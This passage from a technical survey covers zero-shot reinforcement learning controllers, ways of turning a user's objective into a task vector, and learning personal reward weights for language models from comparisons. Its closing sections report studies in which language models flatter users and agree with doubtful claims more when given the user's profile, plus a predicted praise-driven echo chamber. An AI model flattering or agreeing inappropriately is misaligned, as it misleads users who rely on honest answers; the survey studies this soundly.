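A model that predicts several steps ahead has to use its own predictions as inputs, so its errors accumulate. If it adds 1 cm of error to the robot's predicted position at each step and enlarges any existing error by 10%, the total error is about 16 cm after 10 steps and 1.6 m after 30. Replanning after every action corrects the starting point, but not the errors later in the plan. Zholus and colleagues therefore base half of the training loss on chains of the model's own predictions.

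A planner also tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans whose predicted values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the plan that looks best will be overrated by about 3.2. With a million plans, the figure is about 4.9, so searching more plans increases the overestimate. Real errors are not independent, but they are usually largest where data are scarce, and a planner working for someone with unusual goals will consider plans in those areas more often.

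Learned values have the same problem, because training also picks the action that looks best. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset. Forward-backward training then overestimated the value of moving left, and the agent reached neither of two goals. When training penalized the values of actions absent from the data, the agent reached both. They also found that predicted values rose as datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the policies performed poorly. High predicted values are therefore not evidence that a policy will serve a user well.

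The search also takes time at every decision. In the two rooms, a 200-step episode took 13.4 seconds with planning and 0.12 seconds with a goal-conditioned policy. On a real robot arm, V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds per action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), so a 50-action task takes over 13 minutes. Planning by generating video frames would take about 4 minutes per action. Di Ventura and colleagues do not count planning as zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the search creates behaviour that the trained system did not already contain.

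A policy can avoid the delay by using prediction only during training. The robot policy in *La-JEPA* (2026) learns to predict the next 32 frames and to produce actions at the same time, but its actions never depend on the predicted frames. This removes the search, which is where a planner would use a new user's cost function.

### Predicting whole outcomes

Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, avoid chaining predictions but still allow a choice among possible outcomes at the time of use. Ordinary successor features store the average feature totals for one policy, whereas their model learns which totals ψ are possible from each state, given the logged behaviour. A second model, the *readout policy*, outputs an action that leads from a state towards a chosen ψ.

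For a recorded move from s to s′, the algorithm draws a possible outcome ψ′ from the model at s′ and computes

ψ = φ(s) + γψ′.

It trains the outcome model to make ψ likely at s, and the readout policy to choose the recorded action given ψ. Because ψ′ may come from a different trip, the model can combine parts of separate trips into one that no robot ever made.

Suppose the possible outcomes for the delivery robot, in parcels and noise events, are (10, 8), (6, 3) and (5, 1). With the same weights as before, the robot aims for (10, 8) for Noor and (5, 1) for Tomas. It considers only outcomes that the model rates as sufficiently likely, to guard against pursuing an attractive outcome that was predicted in error.

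Zhu and colleagues rank outcomes by a weighted sum, but the same two models would allow other rules. Tomas could ask for as many parcels as possible with at most three noise events, and the robot would pick (6, 3). A weighted sum could select that outcome only if it penalised parcels. The robot would have to update the remaining noise allowance after each step, and the limit would apply to discounted totals unless the developer added a counter.

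The method assumes that an action always has the same effect, and it can choose badly when the effect depends on chance. In the driverless car example, Karl wants to reach the office without stopping at the café. The log holds 990 trips by the café road, and on half of them the car park was full, so the car drove straight on. Those 495 trips had the same outcome as the 10 trips by the bypass, which is the best outcome for Karl. Given this outcome as a goal, the readout policy chooses the café road with probability 495/505, or 98%, even though that road is worth only 2 to Karl on average and the bypass is worth 4. The policy favors the café road because earlier passengers took it far more often, and it doesn't account for the fact that the road led to this outcome only half the time.

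The table compares what each method offers a new user, assuming that the training data cover what the user wants.

| Method | What a user can ask for | What each new user costs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy | One state to reach | A goal state, then one network evaluation per action |
| Hilbert representation | A state to reach, or a weighted sum of learned features | A goal state, or scored examples and one regression |
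| World value function | Destinations with different prices, at fixed travel costs | A price for each destination, then a comparison of destinations |
| Functional reward encoding | Rewards for states, if they resemble the invented rewards | 32 scored states and one pass through the encoder |
| Planning | Any cost computable from predicted states within the horizon | A cost function, then a search at every decision, from 0.07 to 16 seconds in the examples above |
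| Distributional successor features | A weighted sum of features, with other rules possible in principle | Scored examples and one regression, then a search over outcomes at every decision |

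## Turning a stated objective into a task vector

Most of these controllers accept an objective only as a task vector of perhaps 50 numbers, which no user could write by hand. Noor can score some outcomes, point to a doorstep or show the robot what to do, and software must then compute the vector. This step can fail even when the controller is good. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) searched the task vectors of four kinds of pretrained controller and found policies 10–40% better than those the usual calculation picked.

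### Scores, goals and demonstrations

To enter a reward function, a developer samples states from the log, attaches the person's score r(s) to each, and looks for the vector z that brings φ(s) · z closest to the scores. *Ordinary least squares* minimises the average squared error, which gives

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r],

with both averages taken over the scored states. Forward-backward models use the average of B(s) r(s), which is the same regression as long as the scored states come from the training log. If they come from elsewhere, such as last week's deliveries, the average needs a correction. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, multiply it by C C′⁻¹, where C is the average of BBᵀ over the log and C′ is its average over the scored states. Software usually then rescales z to a fixed length.

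Standard tests use 50,000 scored states. A simulator can score them automatically, but a person scoring one per second would need almost 14 hours.

Turning a goal g into a task vector takes much less work, because the vector is B(g). This corresponds to a reward that is zero everywhere except at g. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a simulated humanoid with 50 target poses. Embedding the pose succeeded 50% of the time, while least squares on a score for closeness to the pose succeeded 14% of the time. Someone who has a goal in mind should therefore enter the goal itself rather than a score for closeness to it.

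To turn a demonstration into a task vector, software averages the embeddings φ of its states. *RLZero* (2024) also derives this average from a reward. Each state's reward is its share of the demonstration divided by its share of the log, so a doorstep that makes up 40% of the demonstration and 2% of the log gets 20. Averaging φ over the log, weighted by these rewards, gives the plain average of φ over the demonstration. Everything in the demonstration therefore counts as wanted. If Noor happens to lead the robot across the gravel, the vector favours gravel. The average also loses the order of events, so *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) follows a moving reference by recomputing the vector at every step from a short window of upcoming states.

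### A close fit that picks the wrong place

Suppose Noor wants the robot to wait in a porch, and the controller has one feature for paving and one for a roof. Of 100 sampled states, 90 are on open pavement, with features (1, 0); 8 are in sheds with earth floors, with features (0, 1); and 2 are in the porch, with features (1, 1). Noor gives the porch states a score of 1 and all the others 0.

Least squares returns z = (0.017, 0.197). The 90 pavement states keep the weight on paving close to zero, so the fitted reward in the porch comes almost entirely from the weight on roofs. That weight is near 0.2 because only 2 of the 10 roofed states score 1. The fitted reward is about 0.21 in the porch and 0.20 in the sheds. With γ = 0.98, a robot already in a shed will cross the pavement to the porch only if the porch is at most five steps away, although by Noor's own scores it should go there from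 any distance.

This regression has no constant term, and neither does the formula in Tu and colleagues. Adding one gives paving + roof − 1, which fits Noor's scores exactly. If episodes never end, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the best policy, so a developer could fit the constant, discard it and keep the vector (1, 1). That fixes this example, but often no weighted sum of the learned features fits the scores, even with a constant.

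The vector (1, 1) also shows that squared error can be a misleading way to judge a task vector. Without the constant, it assigns 2 to the porch and 1 to every other place, so it is wrong by 1 in all 100 states. Its total squared error is 100, compared with 1.6 for least squares, but it still sends the robot to the porch from anywhere.

A bound by Tu and colleagues accounts for this. Let Δr be the fitted reward minus the real one, and ΔM the difference in discounted visits between the policy that is best for the fitted reward and the policy that is best for the real one. Then

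value lost ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞,

where the first factor is the total difference in visits from the worst starting state and the second is the largest error in the reward. By the fitted reward, the robot's policy is at least as good as the truly best one. Any real loss must therefore come from states that the two policies visit to different extents and whose rewards the fit got wrong. For (1, 1), the second factor is 1 but the first is 0. Least squares tries to reduce only reward errors, and it minimises their average, not the largest.

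### Fitting the ranking as well

Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. Their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), splits the scored states at a threshold into a high-reward group G and the rest, N. It starts from the least-squares vector z₀ and takes 500 gradient steps to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z) + λ E[(φ(s) · z − φ(s) · z₀)²].

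The first two terms are the *soft-margin loss*. Their exponentials give the most weight to the largest margin violations, so the first term mainly raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second mainly lowers the highest in N. The last term, the *trust-region loss*, keeps the fitted rewards close to those from least squares.

For Noor's porch, we can work out the answer with λ = 0, using the method's own scaling of the rewards. In the table, we rescale each vector to length one.

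| Vector | Fitted reward: pavement | Shed | Porch | Farthest porch for which the robot leaves a shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 5 steps |
| Soft-margin loss alone | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 33 steps |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Any distance |

Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench (a set of simulated mazes and robot-arm puzzles), four simple bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, and a simulated humanoid. Each OGBench result is an average over five ways of learning features.

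| Test | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench, direct measurements | 28.7% success | 35.1% |
| OGBench, camera images | 30.9% success | 34.4% |
| Control Suite, 20 tasks | 563 points | 619 points |
| Humanoid, 45 tasks | 0.50 of an expert's return | 0.65 |

BLS improved results on 18 of 20 Control Suite tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, and the calculation took less than two seconds. But on the humanoid, simpler corrections achieved most of the gain. A regression that gives extra weight to high scores reached 0.61, and so did averaging the embeddings of the top-scoring 5% of states. Starting BLS from the weighted regression instead of least squares raised the result to 0.70.

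BLS also helps when developers add features, which let a controller express more objectives but make the regression more prone to error. In one maze, with the number of scored states fixed, least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features and 9% with 500. BLS succeeded between 79% and 88% of the time for every number of features tested.

The substitute has no guarantee, because Tu and colleagues say that the link between similar rankings and similar visits is an observation. Splitting states into two groups also suits a request like Noor's porch better than it suits a trade-off. For graded rewards, they put the top 5% of states in G and choose λ so that the new vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the old one, an angle of about 18°. With one weight for parcels and one for noise, a turn of that size could raise a noise penalty from 0.5 to 0.99. The robot in the earlier example switches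 to the quieter action at 0.71, so this customer could get an action that scores worse under their own weights, even though the average score might improve.

### What other corrections ask of the user

Asadulaev and colleagues use the same kind of scored log, but judge each candidate vector by where its policy would go. They compute

w(s) = (1 − γ) μ(z) · B(s),

where μ(z) is the average of F over typical starting states. The *density ratio* w(s) estimates how many times more often the policy visits s than the log does. The method then searches for the z with the highest average of w(s)(r(s) − r̄) over the log, where r̄ is the mean score. With exact ratios, the average of w(s) r(s) is the policy's value times 1 − γ. For Karl, that is 1 for the café road and 2 for the bypass, so the method would pick the bypass. Subtracting r̄ matters when the ratios are inexact, because a large constant reward,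 such as a bonus for staying upright, can otherwise make doing nothing look good.

The method requires no extra work from the user, but it ignores states that are missing from the log and can add a penalty that grows as the policy's visits depart from the log's, which works against anyone whose objectives are unusual. Asadulaev and colleagues report a rise from 593 to 627 points on 16 control tasks and from 45% to 47% on OGBench. Tu and colleagues did not reproduce the OGBench gain on a similar set of tasks, where the correction averaged 40.2% and least squares 40.8%. The correction raised the result on one manipulation task from 8% to 34% but lowered it on several mazes.

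If nobody can score a log in advance, the robot can collect scores as it acts. Rupf and colleagues' method, OpTI-BFM, chooses task vectors much as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* does, by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated value. On three simulated bodies, it matched the result from 50,000 scored states within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, which would still take 83 minutes to score at one score per second.

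In one variant, the robot asks for a score only when log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) exceeds a threshold, where φᵀV⁻¹φ is the leverage score used earlier to check coverage. If the features mark districts, λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.1, the robot asks nine times in each district and then stops. On easier tasks, the variant cut the number of scores by a factor of ten or more without reducing performance, though collecting the same number of scores took more episodes.

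Rupf and colleagues prove that, with exact predictions and a reward that the features can express, the total loss over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. If the features miss part of the reward, the bound gains a term proportional to n and no longer guarantees this. If the features don't capture battery use, for example, the robot might not learn to spare the battery however many questions Vera answers. People who change their minds are easier to accommodate. Giving old scores less weight let a simulated walker follow a changing target speed, but reducing their weight too quickly could make the robot settle into poor behaviour.

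Sikchi and colleagues start from the least-squares vector and improve it through practice. Their first method, ReLA, trains a small network to predict the value of whatever part of the reward the features miss, and moves z towards higher total value. This could help Vera a little by finding the existing policy that wears the battery least. The second, LoLA, tries slightly different vectors from the same state, compares the rewards that follow, and shifts z towards the vectors that earned more. ReLA's performance often fell before it improved, while LoLA's rose by about 10% on the Control Suite and 40% on the humanoid within 20 episodes.

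LoLA's comparison requires resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world. ReLA and LoLA both also need informative rewards. On OGBench, where most states give no reward, Tu and colleagues found that after 20 episodes of practice ReLA scored 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, both below the least-squares vector they started from.

| Method | What the person has to score | What else it needs |
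|---|---|---|
| Least squares or BLS | 10,000–50,000 logged states in the tests | Nothing |
| Density-ratio correction | A similar sample of logged states | Typical starting states, and a log that contains the desired behaviour |
| OpTI-BFM | Every step for about five episodes, or only the informative ones | Patience with exploratory behaviour |
| ReLA | Logged states, then every step for tens of episodes | Tolerance for an early drop in performance |
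| LoLA | Logged states, then every step for about 20 episodes | A world that can return to earlier states |

### Words as prompts

Most people would rather type a sentence than score anything. But a sentence has to become a goal, a demonstration or a reward before it can become a vector, and this conversion introduces errors. *RLZero* turns the text into imagined behaviour, matches this to states the robot has already encountered, and averages those states' embeddings to get the vector. Its policies won 83% of comparisons with a baseline that learned from an image-and-language reward. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the figure does not measure how often users got what they meant.

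Language seems to work best for tasks close to those in training. On benchmarks with many different tasks, *TeNet* (2026), which builds policies from text, did better than a method prompted with recorded trajectories, but it did worse when it had to extrapolate to unseen tasks within one family, such as running at a new speed. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) finds that general-purpose language representations carry too little information about behaviour to specify a task. It therefore first trains an encoder on demonstrations with their rewards, then aligns language with it.

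A sentence can also leave out what matters most. Noor and Tomas might both type "deliver the parcels quietly", though one gives noise a penalty of 0.2 and the other 1. The penalty the translator uses comes from its training, so value leakage can easily occur here.

Rewording the objective is a partial check on whether it was translated correctly. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) points out that a robot that opens a drawer has done the task whether the prompt was "open the drawer" or "pull the handle toward you". If two phrasings that mean the same to the user produce different behaviour, the translation is unreliable. Matching behaviour is weaker evidence that the translation is right, since both phrasings may have been given the same wrong noise penalty.

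### Reading the vector back

Before the robot acts, the software should show the person how it has interpreted their objective. Sikchi and colleagues found that quite different task vectors can perform equally well, so showing the vector's raw numbers is no use.

The fitted reward φ(s) · z is easier to judge. Asadulaev and colleagues draw it as a heatmap for rewards shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. The usual calculation makes the shapes too blurry to recognize, and their correction restores them. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* shows similar maps with the robot's path on top. Both papers use the maps to explain their methods but don't test whether users would notice a wrong objective. A ranked list may be enough in simple cases. In Noor's example, the ten states with the highest fitted rewards are the two porch states followed by all eight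 sheds, which get 92% of the porch's reward. Noor would surely object to the sheds.

The policy can be bad even when the reward map is correct, so the person should also see what the robot is predicted to do. The density ratio w(s) gives a map of predicted visits without moving the robot. If the developer has recorded named quantities, their successor features can summarize the plan in a sentence such as "about ten parcels and eight noise events", provided the discounting is removed or explained. These predictions come from the same model as the policy and can share its errors, so a run in a separate simulator is a better check where one exists.

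The display should also show uncertainty about the vector. OpTI-BFM keeps a set of vectors that fit the scores so far, and software can draw several from it and simulate each. If the agent waits in the porch in one simulation and in a shed in another, Noor can point at the porch to show which is right.

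## Learning a person's weights from their choices

All of these ways of entering a reward need numerical scores, which people cannot give for many outcomes. Noor may not know whether a written answer deserves a 6 or a 7, but can easily say which of two answers is better. Developers of language models (systems that generate text) therefore usually learn rewards from comparisons. They then train the model to write answers with high rewards, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

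### From choices to rewards

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, links choices to rewards. If x is a prompt and y and y′ are two answers to it, the probability that a person prefers y is

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen over the other 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is chosen 88% of the time. Training fits the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change them. The differences also reflect how consistently people choose, so someone who often picks by accident will seem to have weak preferences.

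Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward function. Suppose 51% of people firmly prefer y and 49% firmly prefer y′. The pooled rewards for the two answers then differ by only ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that there is no good way to act on this. A model that always gives y disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. A model that knows who is asking could give each person the answer they prefer.

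The pooled difference would also be 0.04 if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked y 51% of the time, in which case personalisation would gain almost nothing. One forced choice per person cannot distinguish these two populations, but asking the same people again can, because people with firm preferences will repeat their answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeated questions and permission to abstain each reveal distinctions that cannot be seen from single forced choices, and that combining them reveals more than either alone.

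### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto and colleagues propose a *reward-feature model*, in which the reward for person h is

r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h.

This is the weighted sum used for successor features, but φ now describes a finished answer. One large network computes φ for everybody, and each person has a short list of weights.

Suppose the network has learned two features, which we can call detail and humour. Answer A has the features (3, 1) and answer B has (1, 2). With weights of (1, 0.5), Noor values A at 3.5 and B at 2, and picks A with 82% probability. With weights of (−0.5, 1), Tomas values A at −0.5 and B at 1.5, and picks B with 88% probability.

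To train the model, a developer needs ordinary comparison data plus an anonymous label that shows which rater made each choice. If the rater chose y over y′, training reduces

−log σ((φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) · w_h).

Training adjusts the shared network using everyone's records, but adjusts Noor's weights using only Noor's. Raters never have to explain their choices. The developer has to limit the number of features and the size of the network, because an overly flexible model can fit each rater separately and learn nothing that carries over to new people.

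When a new user arrives, the software freezes φ and fits only w. This is *logistic regression*, a standard problem with no false optima in which a search could get stuck. Suppose Tomas's weights start at (0, 0), so the model gives each answer a 50% chance, and he picks B. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × (φ(B) − φ(A)) = 0.25 × (−2, 1) = (−0.5, 0.25).

The model now gives B a 78% chance. Tomas's choice doesn't yet show whether he preferred B because it was shorter or because it was funnier, but a second pair with equal detail and different humour would help separate the two reasons. The software also needs a penalty on large weights. Without one, if some set of weights correctly predicts all of Tomas's choices, doubling those weights fits even better, so the regression would keep increasing them forever.

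### More raters or more answers

Barreto and colleagues also asked how far a developer can trust a model's error on the collected comparisons as a guide to its error on the whole population. With m raters who give n answers each, and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the two errors is at most

(1/3m) × [ g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B)) ], with g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. W is the average variance of the loss within one person's answers, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. More answers per rater shrink only W/n. B stays the same, because a thousand more answers from Noor contain no information about Tomas. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01.

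| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same raters barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original 1,000 answers over 1,000 people cuts it by more than half. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is smallest when each rater gives only one. A reward-feature model needs more than that, because one answer cannot determine a rater's weights. A sensible approach is to collect enough answers from each rater to fit the weights, then collect any further answers from new raters.

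If people largely agree, personal weights make the model more flexible without lowering the best achievable error, so it may need more data than a pooled model to do equally well.

### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users so that they would know each user's true preferences. They defined 13 features of an answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users, and always picks the answer with the higher total score on those preferences. Without access to the 13 features, the model had to learn its own from simulated users' choices, on a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers. Barreto and colleagues then tested it on 500 users who had not contributed to training.

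Accuracy rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. When users' tastes became more varied, the pooled model got worse, but a reward-feature model with at least 32 features hardly did. With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Thirty were enough to adapt it well, and more helped only slightly.

Barreto and colleagues also trained a pooled model and then fitted personal weights to its internal features, but this did no better than the pooled model alone. Pooled training probably removes the features that personalisation needs. If half of the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length does not predict the pooled choices, so training does not lead the network to represent it. A developer who discards the rater labels therefore cannot successfully add personal weights later.

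Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in the prompt. This result is little evidence about current models, and the test favoured the reward-feature model because the simulated users did add up weighted features and never made mistakes. In a more realistic test, eight or ten reward models that other developers had trained on human choices took the place of the simulated users. After the experimenters removed examples on which these reward models mostly agreed, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

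### Choosing the questions

Random comparisons waste some of a new user's time. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, a method that uses the same weighted sum of features but chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. PReF selects the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain, using a version of the leverage score φᵀV⁻¹φ from the coverage checks. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

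PReF is also one of the few methods tested on real people. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 30 comparisons. PReF learned from the first 15. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated users who preferred, for example, short or long answers, so features learned this way were useful for real people. The test does not show whether such features can capture less obvious preferences.

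Learning the features from real people is harder because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, and most datasets have no such overlap. The learned features are also not unique. If we multiply the features by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse, every prediction stays the same. A weight of 2 on the third feature therefore has no meaning by itself, and a user can't reuse weights from one trained model in another. Shenfeld and colleagues recovered some meaning by asking GPT-4 to label each feature based on the answers that scored highest and lowest on it, with labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

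*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) starts with named features. Every user gets the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible answers. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire and proposes 20 features, such as how playful an answer is. A smaller language model scores each answer on each feature from 1 to 5, and the software fits weights to each user's choices. After 64 questions in a role-playing game, the method predicted 69% of choices among three options. After 50 questions about how to explain things, it predicted 75% of choices among four, and it did almost as well after 16. However, GPT-4o also simulated all the users, and the paper leaves a study with real people to future work.

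| Method | Questions for a new user | How it chooses questions | Source of features | Tests with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | 10–30 | A sample of comparisons | Raters' choices | None |
| PReF | 10–20 | By uncertainty, one at a time | Raters' choices | 28 volunteers |
| FaST | 16–64 | One questionnaire for everyone | A language model's proposals | None |

A written profile might make the questions unnecessary. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that, on one family of datasets, a ranking model given only a text profile of each user matched a strong method that learns from the user's comparisons. But the test measured word overlap with a reference text, which is a poor substitute for asking users whether they liked the answer. The ranking model also had to learn how to use profiles. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that adding raw profiles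 to the input of ordinary reward models makes their judgements worse.

Comparisons can reveal political or medical details, so some users will want to keep them on their own devices. A reward-feature model allows this for a new user, because fitting a few weights takes little computing power. Learning the shared features without collecting users' comparisons is harder. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that when each device holds few comparisons, the variable meant to capture each person's preferences can become the same for everyone. They reduced the problem by sharing statistical summaries of other users' preferences instead of the comparisons.

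### From weights to answers

The simplest way to apply a user's weights is *best-of-n*. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores each as φ · w, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Given answers A and B, the software sends A to Noor and B to Tomas. In the tests by Barreto and colleagues, the advantage of using individual weights over a pooled reward grew as n rose to 40.

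Best-of-n can only pick from the answers the language model writes. If 1% of its answers have the blunt tone a user wants, 40 attempts include at least one of them only 33% of the time. Thonet and colleagues compared best-of-n with repeatedly training the language model on its own highest-scoring answers, using the same personal rewards. Best-of-n raised a five-point personalisation score by 0.25 in the role-playing game and 0.19 on explanations, while training raised it by 0.46 and 0.57. But training produces a separate model for each user, which loses much of the efficiency of sharing one.

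*Guided decoding* applies the weights while the model is writing. For each candidate next word, software estimates the reward the finished answer will earn and makes words with higher estimates more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used such a method on simulated users based on a survey of real people. With ten comparisons per user, its answers beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time, as judged by a language model. Answers that instead followed instructions the survey's participants had written for themselves won 62% of the time.

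Best-of-n scores a finished text and guided decoding predicts only as far as the end of that text, whereas successor features predict what happens afterwards. Suppose Tomas prefers short answers and asks how to replace a tap, and the shortest answer omits the step of turning off the water. He would choose that answer in a comparison because he compares the answers before starting the job. A successor feature that counted later accidents would lower the answer's value, but learning it would require records of what people did after reading.

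Barreto and colleagues suggest passing w to control methods such as successor features. This works directly if the control model was trained on the same φ. For a conversation, someone would first have to learn how one answer affects the features of later answers.

### Preferences or mistakes

Tomas may also have picked the short answers because he was tired, even though he would have preferred the detail. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we cannot determine which explanation is right from more data on his choices unless we add assumptions about how he chooses.

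They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. We observe only the behaviour, p(R). If Tomas always picks the shorter answer, at least three accounts fit perfectly:

- He wants short answers and chooses what he wants.
- He wants nothing in particular and picks short answers by habit.
- He hates short answers and always chooses what he hates.

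Observing more choices cannot rule out any of these accounts, because all three predict the same choices in every situation. A system that acted on the third would send Tomas the longest answers it could find.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, does not work here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program reproduces Tomas's choices, a few more lines turn it into any of the three accounts above. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify his biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any realistic account also has an opposite of almost the same length, with both the reward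 and the planner reversed.

A personal assistant has to choose between R and −R even though both fit the person's choices, because its next action depends on which one it adopts. Physicists face a similar ambiguity, since we could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways. They still find useful laws, but they can often tolerate several descriptions that make the same predictions, so their success doesn't show that the assistant can ignore the ambiguity.

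The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that people are more likely to choose what they value. If we reversed that assumption and the sign of every weight, the formula would give the same probabilities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited data from it would let us recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. This definition assumes that the model links rewards to choices correctly, so a model can be identifiable and still be wrong about Tomas.

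Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that a developer could try to write down. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for false beliefs and particular biases, which its model infers together with the person's preferences. When several explanations fit a few actions, the model keeps all of those explanations.

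Other kinds of evidence can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that choices made under uncertainty allow more realistic models of error. If a doctor knows that a patient is having a heart attack and fails to treat it, a model can explain the failure only as a random slip or a consistent mistake. If the doctor has to judge from symptoms, the model can also consider whether the doctor gave one symptom too much weight. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions, any method that relies on those records alone must fail at least half the time in one of them. It adds that experiments or reliable statements from the person can tell such worlds apart.

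The software could repeat some of Tomas's comparisons in the morning. If he then prefers detailed answers, tiredness plausibly explains his evening choices. But treating the morning choices as the true ones is another assumption. Asking him directly has a similar weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values.

Assuming that people choose what they like probably does little harm for tone or length, but it is riskier when an answer flatters the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three large collections of human comparisons to check whether people prefer answers that agree with them. Most often, the two answers tied on agreeableness. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three collections, by 10.6, 8.6 and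 1.5 percentage points. The collections differed most when the user had made an invalid moral claim. The margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in a collection where visitors to a public website voted for whichever answer they liked, and −2.3 points in one designed to study diverse values across five countries. How developers ask for comparisons therefore affects whether the fitted weights reward flattery.

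### Personal or pooled rewards

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooling people's preferences serves an average user who does not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the pooled ratings learns to be direct. Someone whose taste is in the minority on formality, length and tone gets a poor result on all three. Thonet and colleagues give a small example using simulated game characters. None of the actions GPT-4o proposed suited one character, an aggressive half-orc, very well, and even the best of them scored 2.87 out of 5. The personalised model inferred the character's tastes from these poor options and scored 3.30.

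Critics worry that a system that learns what people like to hear will create an echo chamber. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, describes how this could happen. A user with an inflated view of their abilities gets praise, returns with similar questions and gets more praise. This cycle is a prediction, because the audit did not follow users over time. The audit did find that the models flattered most when users sought praise for themselves, and that simple guardrails reduced this flattery by 60.9%.

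Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of personal information more directly. They gave 14 language models prompts that invited agreement with a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user. The user's own profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were text in the prompt, so the experiment did not test learned weights. Learned weights could have a similar effect if one of the features measures agreement and the user tends to choose agreeable answers.

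Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but points out that pooled models also influence opinion, by making people's views more alike. She cites a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on disputed questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models. Her solution is *bounded personalisation*. Users may set style, tone and level of detail freely, but value-laden topics require safeguards. Factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone.

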